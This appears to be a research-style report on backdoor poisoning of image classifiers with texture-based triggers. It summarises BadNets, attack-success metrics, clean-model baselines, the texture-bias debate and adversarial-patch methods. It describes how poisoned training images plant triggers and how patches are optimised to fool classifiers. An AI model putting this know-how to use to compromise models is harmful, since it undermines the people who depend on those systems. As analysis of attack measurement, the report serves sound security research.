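# Backdoor triggers that exploit texture bias in image classifiers

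## Backdoors, image texture and how an attack is measured

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. A backdoored classifier usually assigns any picture containing the trigger to one class chosen by the attacker, called the target class. It handles all other pictures as its owner expects, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor.

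Many triggers in the research literature are arbitrary, such as a coloured square or a patch of noise. Some attacks use a trigger made of texture, the surface pattern of things like fur or orange peel, because there is evidence that image classifiers rely heavily on texture to recognise objects. Judging whether this helps an attacker requires a reasonably exact definition of texture and a measure of attack success that separates the backdoor's effect from the texture's.

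### How poisoned images plant a backdoor

A classifier is a function with many adjustable weights. Training on labelled images adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the labels. Training does not check that the labels are correct. An attacker who can add altered images to the training set can therefore teach the model a false rule alongside the true ones, which researchers call poisoning.

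Gu, Liu and colleagues gave the standard demonstration in *BadNets*. Their baseline network misclassified 0.5% of test images of handwritten digits. They copied randomly chosen training images, added a bright pixel or a small pattern of pixels to the bottom right corner of each copy, and gave the copies the labels they wanted. They then added the copies to the training set and trained the network again. For the single-pixel trigger, they tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. Error on clean digits stayed between 0.45% and 0.67%, and every network gave the attacker's label to at least 99.91% of the digits with the pixel.

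A poisoned image is x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·t, where x is the original picture, t the trigger pattern, and m a mask that is 1 where the patch covers the picture and 0 elsewhere. The relabelled images have only t in common, so training can reduce the loss on them most easily by associating t with the new label. Gu and colleagues found signs of this inside trained networks. Some filters in the digit network respond to the trigger alone, and some groups of neurons in a later model for traffic signs fire only when the trigger is present.

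The traffic-sign model was trained on 8,612 images of US signs. Gu and colleagues pasted a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower onto the stop signs, each about the size of a Post-it note, and relabelled the signs as speed limits. The three backdoored models classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of such stop signs, respectively, as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% for the network trained without a backdoor and 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% for the backdoored ones. Average accuracy therefore suffered little, but with the bomb as trigger, accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a careful buyer might well notice.

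### What the standard measures count

The poisoning rate is the share of training images that the attacker has altered or added. A low rate makes a backdoor harder to plant and harder to find. In *SoK*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) trained 11,120 backdoored models with different settings and concluded that trigger size had more influence than the poisoning rate.

Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary images without the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of test images with the trigger on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, define both as probabilities over a test set. With f for the model and y for the true label, they come to:

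clean accuracy = Pr[ f(x) = y ]

attack success rate = Pr[ f(x′) = target class ]

Counting test images that already belong to the target class can inflate the attack success rate. If the test set has ten classes of equal size, a perfect classifier that ignores the trigger still scores 10%, because it labels the target-class images correctly. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* by counting only images from other classes.

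Object detectors draw boxes around objects as well as naming them, so their ordinary performance needs a different measure, usually mean average precision (mAP). Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are right, and recall is the share of the real objects that it finds. If the detector reports boxes at lower confidence, recall goes up and precision generally goes down. Average precision summarises precision over the whole range of recall for one class, and mAP is the mean over all classes. For detectors, the attack success rate is the share of triggered images in which the error that the attacker wants occurs, such as a box labelled "banana" around the trigger.

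### The clean-model baseline

A pattern can also make an unaltered model misclassify an image. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) searched for a sticker that would make ordinary classifiers label images "toaster". Their method pastes a patch onto many images at random positions, sizes and angles, and adjusts its pixels step by step to raise the average log-probability of "toaster". When they laid the printed sticker on a table beside a banana, the output of VGG16, a widely used classifier, changed from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%. A picture of a real toaster, which they used as a control, was much less effective.

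Such a sticker is an adversarial patch. The attacker can't change the model, so they must search for a pattern it already responds to. A backdoor attacker instead corrupts the model, and can use almost any pattern as the trigger because training links that pattern to the target class. Gu and colleagues draw this distinction, and report that their backdoor attack worked with every sticker they tried.

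The distinction is clear by definition, but a success rate measured on a poisoned model does not reflect it, because part of the trigger's success may come from weaknesses the model would have had anyway. These weaknesses can be large. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports a patch that covers 0.9% of the picture and makes an unpoisoned VGG16 assign 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, to a single class. The paper calls such weaknesses natural backdoors and reports 315 of them in 56 downloaded models. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) warns that a backdoor detector may flag a clean model because of such flaws.

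Measuring a backdoor's effect therefore requires a clean-model baseline, which is how often the same trigger produces the chosen output in an unpoisoned model. If a trigger succeeds on 90% of images in a poisoned model and on 60% in a clean one, poisoning added 30 percentage points. Reporting only the 90% would make the backdoor's effect look three times as large as it was.

Huang and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 1% of the training images poisoned. They call a trigger neutral if it does not change a clean model's prediction, positive if it pushes the prediction towards the target class, and negative if it pushes it away. Their neutral trigger was the BadNets patch. The other two were faint perturbations, computed for each image using a separate clean network.

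| Trigger | Success in a clean model | Success in a poisoned model | Added by poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch (neutral) | 0.52% | 99.87% | 99.35 points |
| Perturbation towards the target class (positive) | 74.82% | 99.91% | 25.09 points |
| Perturbation away from the target class (negative) | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.01 points |

The patch and the positive trigger succeed almost equally often on the poisoned model. Nearly all of the patch's success comes from the backdoor, whereas the positive trigger also fools the clean model on three in four images. Subtracting the clean-model baseline can understate a backdoor's effect, though, because a trigger that starts at 75% cannot gain more than 25 points. If we assume that the images that fooled the clean model also fooled the poisoned one, poisoning made both triggers work on nearly all of the remaining images. A small gain over a high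 baseline therefore doesn't prove that the backdoor is weak, and a reader needs both the baseline and the poisoned model's success rate.

Gu and colleagues do not give this baseline for their stop signs, but the network trained on clean data still recognised 81.3% of stop signs with the yellow square on them, so it can have misread at most 18.7% as speed limits. Poisoning must therefore account for roughly 70 or more of the 90.3 points.

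### Texture, and the Gram matrix as its measure

Texture is local surface pattern whose statistics stay the same when its parts are rearranged. If a photograph of gravel is cut into tiles and shuffled, it still shows gravel, but a bicycle would be lost because it is defined mostly by its shape, meaning its outline and the arrangement of its parts. Texture depends on how the values at different points are related, while colour is a property of single points. In practice the two are hard to separate, and most of this research uses a measure that picks up both.

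The idea that statistics can describe a texture is much older than modern neural networks. de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, trace it to the vision scientist Béla Julesz, who proposed that people perceive texture through local correlations between features of an image. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, carried the idea over to the features inside a trained classifier. A convolutional network processes a picture in layers, and each layer consists of channels. A channel is a coarse map of the picture that records how strongly one learned feature, perhaps a diagonal edge or a fine dimpled pattern, is present at each position. Gatys and colleagues summarised a layer by asking, for every pair of channels, how strongly the two occur together.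 The answers form a table, the Gram matrix:

G(c,c′) = (1/CHW) × the sum over positions of F(c)·F(c′)

Here F(c) is the strength of channel c at a position, C is the number of channels, and H and W are the height and width of the map. Gatys and colleagues used the plain sum. Johnson, Alahi and Fei-Fei included the factor 1/CHW, which corrects for layer size, in *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution* (2016).

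A layer with two channels over four positions might have strengths (1,0,2,1) and (0,1,2,0). The factor is 1/(2×4), or one eighth. The entry for the first channel with itself is (1+0+4+1)/8 = 0.75, and the entry for the second with itself is (0+1+4+0)/8 = 0.625. The entry for the two together is (0+0+4+0)/8 = 0.5, all of it from the third position, the only place where both features are present.

Swapping the first and third positions in both channels gives (2,0,1,1) and (2,1,0,0). Every entry in the matrix stays the same, because the sum runs over the same products in a different order. Swapping them in only the second channel leaves the two self-entries unchanged but lowers the joint entry to 0.25, because the strong responses no longer coincide. The matrix therefore depends on which features occur together but not on where they occur, which is why it represents texture and not layout.

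To show that Gram matrices capture what we ordinarily mean by texture, Gatys and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted its pixels until its matrices matched those of a given photograph. When they used matrices from enough layers, the result was almost indistinguishable from the original texture, though the details were in different places. The method failed when the network had random weights, so it depends on the learned features as well as the Gram matrix formula.

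The matrix discards a picture's global arrangement, but not all of its layout. Each feature responds to the arrangement inside a small region of the picture, and these regions grow larger in deeper layers. Gatys and colleagues also noticed a yellow box that kept reappearing near the bottom left corner of their synthetic textures, and traced it to channels that respond to the border of the image.

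Gram matrices discard global layout but keep enough information to identify most objects. Gatys and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the Gram matrices of one late layer, and its top five predictions included the correct class for 87.7% of ImageNet images, compared with 88.6% for the full network. The information needed for classification is therefore available without global layout, but showing that the network itself relies on it would take a different kind of experiment.

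Texture as a network measures it also differs somewhat from texture as people see it. De Paolis and colleagues took 5,640 images that people had sorted into 47 kinds of texture, such as "striped" or "woven", computed Gram matrices with twelve networks, and used an algorithm to group the images by similarity. The best grouping carried about 2.7 bits of information about the human categories, out of a possible 5.5. A different grouping method might recover more, but the gap is wide enough to affect how an attack should be described. A trigger that matches the Gram matrices of banana photographs has the texture of bananas as a network measures it, but a person may not see the likeness.

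### Putting texture into a trigger

The Gram matrix also made it possible to transfer texture between images. Style transfer redraws one image with the textures and colours of another while keeping the first image's layout. *MetaStyle* (2018), a later paper on the technique, credits the original method to the same three researchers and gives the quantity to minimise as a weighted sum of two losses. The content loss measures how much the new image's features differ, position by position, from those of the image that supplies the layout. The style loss measures the difference between the new image's Gram matrices and those of the image that supplies the texture. An attacker can restyle a whole image or only a small patch and use the style as the trigger.

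A backdoor can carry over from the model where the attacker planted it to other models built from that one. Training a vision model from scratch is expensive, so developers commonly download one that someone else has pre-trained on a large collection of images. They keep its main part, the backbone, which turns an image into features, and attach a new component that turns the features into answers for their own downstream task, such as detecting or outlining objects. They then fine-tune the combined model on a smaller dataset, sometimes adjusting only the new component. If the backbone responds to a trigger, the finished model may respond to it too. Gu and colleagues tested a simple case by retraining the last layers of a backdoored US traffic-sign model on clean images of Swedish signs. Part of the backdoor survived. The trigger cut the new model's accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%, whereas a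 model built in the same way from a network without a backdoor went from 72.7% to 70.2%. However, Gu and colleagues had trained the US model to give randomly selected wrong labels to signs with the trigger, so the test doesn't show whether a link to one particular target class would also survive.

An attacker can use texture to hide a trigger from people or to exploit what a model has already learned. Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing*, use it to hide a trigger in attacks on models that handle both images and text. They tint a faintly textured trigger to match its background, and the texture need not resemble anything the model has learned. This report is about the second use, in which the model already recognises the texture. For example, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition*,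 give a patch the texture of the target class, hoping that the backdoor will survive fine-tuning for a new task. Such a trigger may well be positive in Huang and colleagues' sense. If a clean network already recognises the patch as a banana, some of the trigger's success will not come from poisoning, and only a clean-model baseline can show how much.

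## The experiments on whether image classifiers rely on texture

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether classifiers rely on texture or shape, using pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. They concluded that convolutional neural networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet rely mostly on texture. Other researchers have since challenged both the method and the conclusion.

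### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos and colleagues chose 16 everyday categories, such as cat, bottle and truck, and collected ten photographs of objects on a white background and three photographs of texture for each. The elephant textures were close-ups of skin. Bottles have no distinctive surface, so the researchers used pictures of many bottles side by side. They kept only photographs that all their test networks classified correctly, then used style transfer to redraw the objects in the textures. This produced 1,280 pictures, of which they set aside 80 in which shape and texture came from the same category.

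The best-known picture is a cat with elephant skin. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, labelled the original cat a tabby with 71.1% confidence and the skin alone an Indian elephant with 81.4%. It labelled the combined picture an Indian elephant with 63.9%, followed by indri, a kind of lemur, with 26.4% and black swan with 9.6%. All other classes, including cats, shared the remaining 0.1% or so. The top three classes were the same, in the same order, for the skin alone.

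Ten people and four networks classified the whole set. The people saw each picture for a fraction of a second, followed by visual noise to limit further processing, and had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Their instructions did not mention shape or texture. The networks had all trained on ImageNet, and the researchers converted its 1,000 labels into the 16 categories. They then computed:

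shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

| | Answers by shape | Answers by texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The shape bias formula leaves out every answer that names neither category. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran their own ResNet-50 on the same pictures. It gave the texture's category for 48.4% of them, the shape's for 11.7%, and something else for the remaining 40%. Its shape bias was 19.5%, close to the original figure but based on only about 60% of the pictures.

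As a control, Geirhos and colleagues also told some participants to ignore shape. These participants still showed a substantial shape bias, so the human result does not depend much on how people understood the task. The networks' result was less stable, because their texture bias was weaker in another control, where the researchers cut textures out along an object's outline and placed them on a white background instead of using style transfer.

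### How far training sets the bias

To see whether a network could learn to use shape, Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet by redrawing every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting picked at random from about 79,000. The painting's texture has nothing to do with the object, so a network that relies on texture will fail. A standard ResNet-50 put the right class among its top five guesses for only 16.4% of these pictures. A ResNet-50 trained on them reached 79.0%, and its shape bias was 81%, compared with 22% for the standard network. On ordinary photographs, it reached 82.6% without fine-tuning, compared with 92.9% for the standard network.

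The researchers took this to mean that texture bias comes from ImageNet and not from the design of the networks. They also argued that shape-based features are more useful, because a ResNet-50 trained on both sets of pictures and then fine-tuned on ImageNet made a better backbone for object detection than the standard network, with a mean average precision of 75.1% against 70.7%. Shape bias is an unlikely explanation for this gain. The network trained only on stylised pictures, which had the strong shape bias, scored 70.6%. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, also measured the fine-tuned network's shape bias on the cue-conflict pictures and found it was 22.9%, close to the standard network's 22.2%. Fine-tuning on ordinary photographs had apparently undone most of the shift, which matters for anyone considering shape-biased training as a defence.

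Hermann and colleagues found that much more ordinary changes to training also shift the bias. Developers routinely alter training pictures at random (data augmentation), and the usual recipe crops each picture to a random part that can be as small as 8% of the whole. Such a crop often removes an object's outline but leaves its surface visible. Cropping to the centre instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. In a separate series with random crops, adding colour distortion, blur and noise brought it to 36.1%. Keeping at least 64% of the picture in every crop raised it to 48.7%, and applying the changes more often and training for longer raised it to 62.2%. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1% over these steps. By 2019, then, there was good evidence that texture bias depends on the training recipe as well as the network.

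Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues instead that convolution itself causes the bias, because it builds everything up from small neighbourhoods. Kayyam trained small networks to tell squares filled with stripes from circles filled with dots, so that either shape or texture was enough to distinguish them. When the fillings were swapped, the networks followed the texture. But a plain network without any convolution also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, which casts doubt on the claim that convolution is to blame.

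### Removing one cue at a time

The cue-conflict pictures became the standard way to measure texture bias. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that these pictures measure it poorly. They point out that style transfer copies colours and pieces of contour along with the texture. It also covers the background, so a network receives much more texture than shape. The icons that people clicked on showed silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape. More fundamentally, they argue that the experiments should measure which cue a network needs to recognise ordinary pictures, but a forced choice shows which cue is more conspicuous.

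*A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (Tartaglini, Vong and Lake, 2022) provides independent support for the point about the background. The researchers gradually faded the texture around the object to white. For each picture, they checked whether a network's features were closer to those of a picture with the same shape or one with the same texture. ResNet-50 matched by shape in about 2% of trials when the background was fully textured and in slightly more than half when it was white. Vision transformers, a newer type of network, reached 70% to 80% with a white background.

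In a paper revised in January 2026, Burgert and colleagues took 800 ordinary photographs from 16 categories and weakened one kind of feature at a time. They disrupted an object's overall shape by cutting the picture into a 3×3 grid and shuffling the pieces. Shuffling a 6×6 grid also disrupted local shape, meaning the contours of an object's parts. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine detail while keeping most edges, and removed colour by converting pictures to greyscale. Twenty people did the same task, this time choosing from written names.

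The results are relative accuracies, meaning accuracy on the altered pictures divided by accuracy on the originals. The table includes two transformers, which compare patches from across the whole picture, whereas a convolutional network combines neighbouring patches. One of the transformers, CLIP, learned by matching pictures with captions.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
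|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, and that modern training reduces this dependence. The drop to 27.6% is hard to reconcile with a network that uses only fine texture. The pictures were 224 pixels wide, so each piece of the 6×6 grid was about 37 pixels across, and any pattern finer than that survives inside the pieces. With 75-pixel pieces, the same network kept 83.2% of its accuracy, which suggests that it needs structures between about 37 and 75 pixels across, perhaps an eye or part of a wheel.

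The comparison with texture is weaker than it looks in the table, because the alterations were not equally strong. The researchers found that the 6×6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape signal, while a smoothing filter nearly identical to the one they used left 52% of the texture signal. A stronger filter might have reduced the networks' accuracy more. Shuffling also introduces artificial edges where the pieces meet. Using an 8×8 grid, the researchers tested the effect of these edges by drawing them onto unshuffled pictures. The edges alone reduced the basic ResNet-50 to 54% of its normal accuracy, and real shuffling reduced it to 7%, so the edges could account for about half of the loss.

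The disagreement is also partly about how to define texture. Geirhos and colleagues count a crowd of bottles as a texture, although each bottle has a shape, because the statistics are the same across the picture. Burgert and colleagues define texture as repetitive pattern and fine surface detail, and count the contours of parts as shape. A network that recognises a cat by scattered bits of ear and whisker could be texture-biased by the older definition and shape-reliant by the newer one. Neither group's results suggest that the basic ResNet-50 sees as people do. Reducing texture lowered its accuracy by a fifth, compared with 2% for people.

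### Scoring shape and texture separately

Kim and colleagues object that many of the cue-conflict pictures are hard to interpret. In their survey, people identified the shape's category in 78% of cases and the texture's in only 42%. They also object to measuring shape bias as a ratio, because a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20% right.

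Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, shows one cue at a time. It uses 6,000 photographs from 20 classes. People recognise ten of the classes mainly by shape, such as hourglass, and the other ten mainly by texture, such as strawberry or cheetah. For the shape classes, the researchers reduced each object to white contours on black. For the texture classes, they cut patches from inside the object and rearranged them. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

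The score depends on where the correct class comes in the network's ranking of all 1,000 ImageNet classes:

sensitivity = average over pictures of 1/r, where r is the rank of the correct class

A first place counts as 1, a second place as 0.5 and a hundredth place as 0.01. Kim and colleagues compute this score separately for shapes and textures, then divide the shape score by the sum of the two to get a shape preference. With separate scores, one can see changes that don't show up in the older ratio. After strong adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist tiny malicious changes to its input, a ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 74% on the cue-conflict pictures, but its shape sensitivity was 0.43, lower than the standard network's 0.56. It looked more human by the older ratio even though it had become less responsive to both texture and shape.

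In the table below, the cue-conflict column gives the share of shape answers when the networks could choose from their full list of labels.

| Network | Type | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape share in cue conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | CNN | 0.05 | 0.72 | 5% |
| VGG-16 | CNN | 0.55 | 0.67 | 10% |
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 0.56 | 0.57 | 19% |
| ResNet-152 | CNN | 0.64 | 0.52 | 26% |
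| ViT-B | Transformer | 0.72 | 0.64 | 34% |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 0.80 | 0.75 | 24% |
| CMT-B | Transformer with convolution | 0.89 | 0.62 | 33% |

BagNet-9 draws its evidence from windows only nine pixels wide, so it can hardly use shape. Convolutional networks that take in a larger region tend to score higher on shape (a correlation of 0.94) and lower on texture. The transformers score higher on shape than most of the convolutional networks, but they also had a richer training recipe. A ResNet-50 with a modern recipe scored 0.83 on shape and 0.67 on texture, both higher than ViT-B, so we can't attribute the whole difference to architecture.

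ResNet-50 shows almost no texture preference on this benchmark. That result calls for caution because the shape and texture scores come from different classes. Any network would score equally on both if the researchers had made the two sets equally hard for it, and white lines on black are much less like a photograph than rearranged cheetah fur is. Kim and colleagues also judge their benchmark partly by whether it shows the effects they expected from various kinds of training, which is reasonable but not quite independent evidence. The separate shape and texture sensitivities are more informative than the preference, because they show that networks can recognise many classes from texture alone and that the better ones can also recognise classes from contours alone.

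### Vision-language models

Many current systems combine an image network with a language model so that users can ask questions about a picture. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested a range of these systems on the cue-conflict pictures. When the models had to pick a category, their shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. CLIP, which supplies the image network for many of them, scored about 60% by itself. Prompts that asked for shape or texture moved one model's shape bias between 49% and 72% without much effect on its accuracy.

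These systems date from 2023 and 2024, so their exact numbers are weak evidence about the models people use at the end of 2026. More recent measurements on image networks with large-scale pre-training gave similar results. Kim and colleagues found a significant shape preference in all the versions of OpenCLIP and DINOv2 that they tested, although the cue-conflict pictures showed this preference in only one of the three OpenCLIP models. A network can prefer shape without taking in the whole arrangement of an object. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports a separate test of that ability on 86 networks, and neither their accuracy nor their shape bias fully explains the scores.

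If textured triggers work because of texture bias, they should work best on older convolutional networks with basic training and less well on CLIP-type models. An attack that works equally well on both probably works for some other reason.

### What could make a striped patch work

Suppose an attacker uses a patch of zebra stripes as the trigger for the target class "zebra". The patch could work through its texture, as the papers that propose such attacks assume, or through the stripes' sharp local edges or characteristic colours. Gram matrices capture all three, so a patch made by matching them has the same mixture of cues that Burgert and colleagues criticise in the cue-conflict pictures. We could not tell from a high success rate which cue was responsible.

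Their suppression results weaken the attackers' assumption less than the title of their paper suggests. Suppression measures whether a network can classify pictures without a cue, whereas a trigger adds a cue to a picture that still has all its others, and only has to be strong enough to change the answer. A network may recognise zebras well without fine texture and still answer "zebra" when a patch of zebra texture is added to another picture. The texture scores in REFINED-BIAS are more relevant to triggers. On average, convolutional networks ranked the correct class first for 63% of its texture pictures, which had no outline.

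In those pictures, however, the texture fills the frame, as it does in the cue-conflict set. A trigger patch usually covers a small part of a picture that also shows some other object in full. Tartaglini and colleagues found that removing texture from the background was enough to shift every model they tested towards shape. ResNet-50's 78% rate of texture answers therefore can't be used to predict how often a small patch will fool an unpoisoned network. Poisoning can train a network to respond to a small texture patch, but it can also train one to respond to a plain yellow square.

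Reliance on texture also varies by class. When Burgert and colleagues repeated their test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, ResNet-50 relied more on local shape than on texture for 88% of them. Notable exceptions included zebra, corn, spider's web and stone wall, where disrupting local shape did unusually little harm. Zebra stripes are therefore a favourable case for the texture explanation, and success with them would not show that the same method works for a truck. Colour alone looks like the weakest cue in an unpoisoned network, because accuracy almost vanished when the researchers removed shape and texture and left only colour. A poisoned network could still learn to respond to a colour if that was the easiest way to recognise the trigger.

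Altering the patch and measuring the attack success rate again would separate the explanations. Each predicts a different pattern of results:

| Change to the zebra patch | If texture statistics matter | If local edges matter | If colour matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the stripes other colours of the same brightness | Success holds | Success holds | Success falls |
| Scatter the pixels at random | Success falls | Success falls | Success holds |
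| Keep one piece of stripe edge, with plain black and white on either side | Success falls | Success holds | Success holds |

Converting the patch to greyscale, the usual test for colour, would be useless here because a zebra is already black and white. It would work for a banana or an orange. A later section describes an ablation of colour against texture in a real trigger. Real results would probably be less clear than those in the table, because a network can use several cues at once and scattering the pixels creates a new fine-grained texture.

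Researchers would have to run these tests on both an unpoisoned and a poisoned network, because the results may differ. The unpoisoned network might respond to the texture of the stripes, while the backdoor responds to a single edge that happened to be in every poisoned picture. Researchers would also need a comparison patch with the texture of another class, such as giraffe, trained as a trigger for "zebra" in the same way. If the giraffe patch succeeded as often as the striped one, the stripes' resemblance to the target class would not have contributed to the success rate, however strongly the network relies on texture.

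## Textures that mislead models nobody has poisoned

A clean classifier already responds in some way to any texture an attacker might choose as a trigger, and that response is the clean-model baseline. Researchers have measured it with adversarial patches, texture-only images, and patterns derived from dataset statistics.

### A patch that starts from texture

In *Bias-based Universal Adversarial Patch Attack for Automatic Check-out* (2020), Liu, Wang and colleagues attacked shop systems that use a camera to recognise and count a customer's goods. Goods often carry stickers and tags, so a small printed patch would not look out of place. They targeted a ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, that sorted photographs into 200 grocery products. They wanted a single patch that would make it misread any product, and any wrong answer would do. Aishan Liu, the first author, later led the work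 on the Pre-trained Trojan attack.

The method begins with hard examples, which are photographs that the classifier gets wrong or is unsure about. These lie close to the boundaries between classes, where a small change can alter the answer. Liu and colleagues combined the textures of 200 hard examples into one picture by minimising

fusion loss = average squared difference between the picture's Gram matrix and those of the hard examples − λ × entropy of the classifier's output

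The first term gives the picture the textures of the hard examples. The second favours high entropy, which means the classifier spreads its confidence over many classes, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The pixels with the most influence on the classifier form a starting patch, called the textural prior. Liu and colleagues then adjusted the patch's pixels to make the classifier fail, much as Brown and colleagues did with their toaster sticker.

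The patch covered about 0.4% of the image. With it in place, the classifier recognised only 5.42% of products, compared with 19.78% to 38.89% for patches made by three earlier methods. A patch trained on only half of the products still reduced accuracy on the other half to 7.23%. Liu and colleagues also stuck printed patches on four real products and took 80 photographs. The recognition rate fell from 100% to 56.25% on the shopping platform Taobao and from 95% to 55% on its competitor JD.

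To find out how much the textural prior contributed, Liu and colleagues repeated the second stage from different starting patches.

| Starting patch | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| Plain white | 17.67% |
| Random noise | 18.96% |
| A single hard example | 16.11% |
| Pattern from an earlier method | 21.10% |
| Combined textures of easy photographs | 24.09% |
| Combined textures of hard examples | 5.42% |

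Starting from plain white, which has no texture, still produced a patch that defeated the classifier more than 80% of the time, so most of the damage comes from the second stage. Starting from the textures of easy photographs worked less well than starting from plain white, so texture as such does not seem to help. The textural prior probably has an advantage because it is closest to the class boundaries, as Liu and colleagues found when they measured the distances.

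The patch also affected networks it was not made for very unevenly. Accuracy fell to 22.24% for ResNet-101 and 31.68% for AlexNet, but only to 73.72% for VGG-16, where Brown and colleagues' method did just as well. If texture bias determined vulnerability, VGG-16 should have suffered most, because it had the strongest bias of the four networks Geirhos and colleagues tested. The comparison is rough because the networks attacked with the patch were trained to classify groceries rather than ImageNet classes, but it gives little support to the idea that the patch works through texture bias.

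### What a texture does on its own

In *Explorations in Texture Learning*, Hoak and McDaniel (2024) gave an ordinary ResNet-50 the 5,640 texture photographs that de Paolis and colleagues later used, and recorded which of the 1,000 ImageNet classes it assigned to each.

| Texture | Most common answer | Second most common |
|---|---|---|
| Honeycombed | Honeycomb, 73.1% | Chain mail, 7.1% |
| Cobwebbed | Spider's web, 65.5% | Poncho, 4.6% |
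| Striped | Zebra, 38.1% | Tiger, 16.9% |
| Dotted | Bib, 24.8% | Shower curtain, 14.8% |
| Scaly | Honeycomb, 13.5% | Tile roof, 7.1% |

A person would expect only some of these answers. Few people would connect dots with bibs, but Hoak and McDaniel easily found polka dots in several of ImageNet's bib photographs. No fish or reptile appeared among the top answers for pictures of scales. It is therefore unsafe to guess a trigger's clean-model baseline from what its texture looks like to a person.

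The result for stripes is directly relevant to the zebra patch, though the photographs show real objects of many kinds, and some of the striped ones may show zebras. A deeper network, ResNet-152, labeled slightly more of the striped photographs "zebra" (42.6%).

A larger study followed in December 2024. Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, used 362,880 synthetic pictures of 56 textures. ResNet-50 was more than 96% confident in its answer for over 25,000 of them, or about 7%. The researchers scored the link between each texture and each class with what they call the texture association value:

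TAV = P(class | texture) × (1 − H of the texture) × P(texture | class) × (1 − H of the class)

P(class | texture) is the share of a texture's pictures that the network assigns to the class. P(texture | class) is the share of the texture pictures assigned to that class that show the texture. H is entropy, which here measures how widely a texture's pictures scatter over the classes, or a class's pictures over the textures. The formula makes sense only if H runs from 0 to 1. A texture-class pair scores highly when the network assigns the texture's pictures mainly to that class and assigns few other textures to it.

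The strongest texture-class pairs for ResNet-50 were braided with knot, spiralled with coil, wavy with wig, waffled with waffle iron, and knitted with cardigan. For stripes, the strongest class was the chime, a row of hanging metal tubes, and Hoak and colleagues also found high values for solar dish and radiator. These results are compatible with the earlier 38.1%, because the score penalises classes that several textures lead to and the pictures were different. But they suggest that a network can respond quite differently to different patterns described as "striped". An attacker who wants the network to predict "zebra" needs a zebra's stripes, and a fair baseline must use exactly the same stripes as the attack.

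### Texture in ordinary and misleading photographs

Hoak and colleagues also tested whether texture determines how networks classify photographs of whole objects. They compared a network's output probabilities for each photograph with a profile of the network's responses to each texture, and assigned the photograph the texture that matched most closely. They called the most common texture in each class the dominant one. The networks were up to 66 percentage points more accurate on photographs with the dominant texture of their class than on the rest.

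They applied the same method to ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs that its makers chose because ImageNet classifiers misclassify them with high confidence. ResNet-50 gets none of them right. In more than 90% of the photographs, the texture the method identified did not match the dominant texture of the true class. In up to 60%, it matched the dominant texture of the wrong class the network predicted. Hoak and colleagues conclude that texture bias explains why these photographs mislead the networks.

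However, their method infers the texture from the network's own output. If a network classifies a photograph of a butterfly on a wire fence as "honeycomb", its output resembles its output for honeycombed pictures, so the method reports a honeycombed texture whether or not the photograph contains one. Likewise, when the network classifies a photograph correctly, the method tends to report the dominant texture of the correct class. The method would therefore find some link between texture and accuracy even if texture played no part in the network's decisions.

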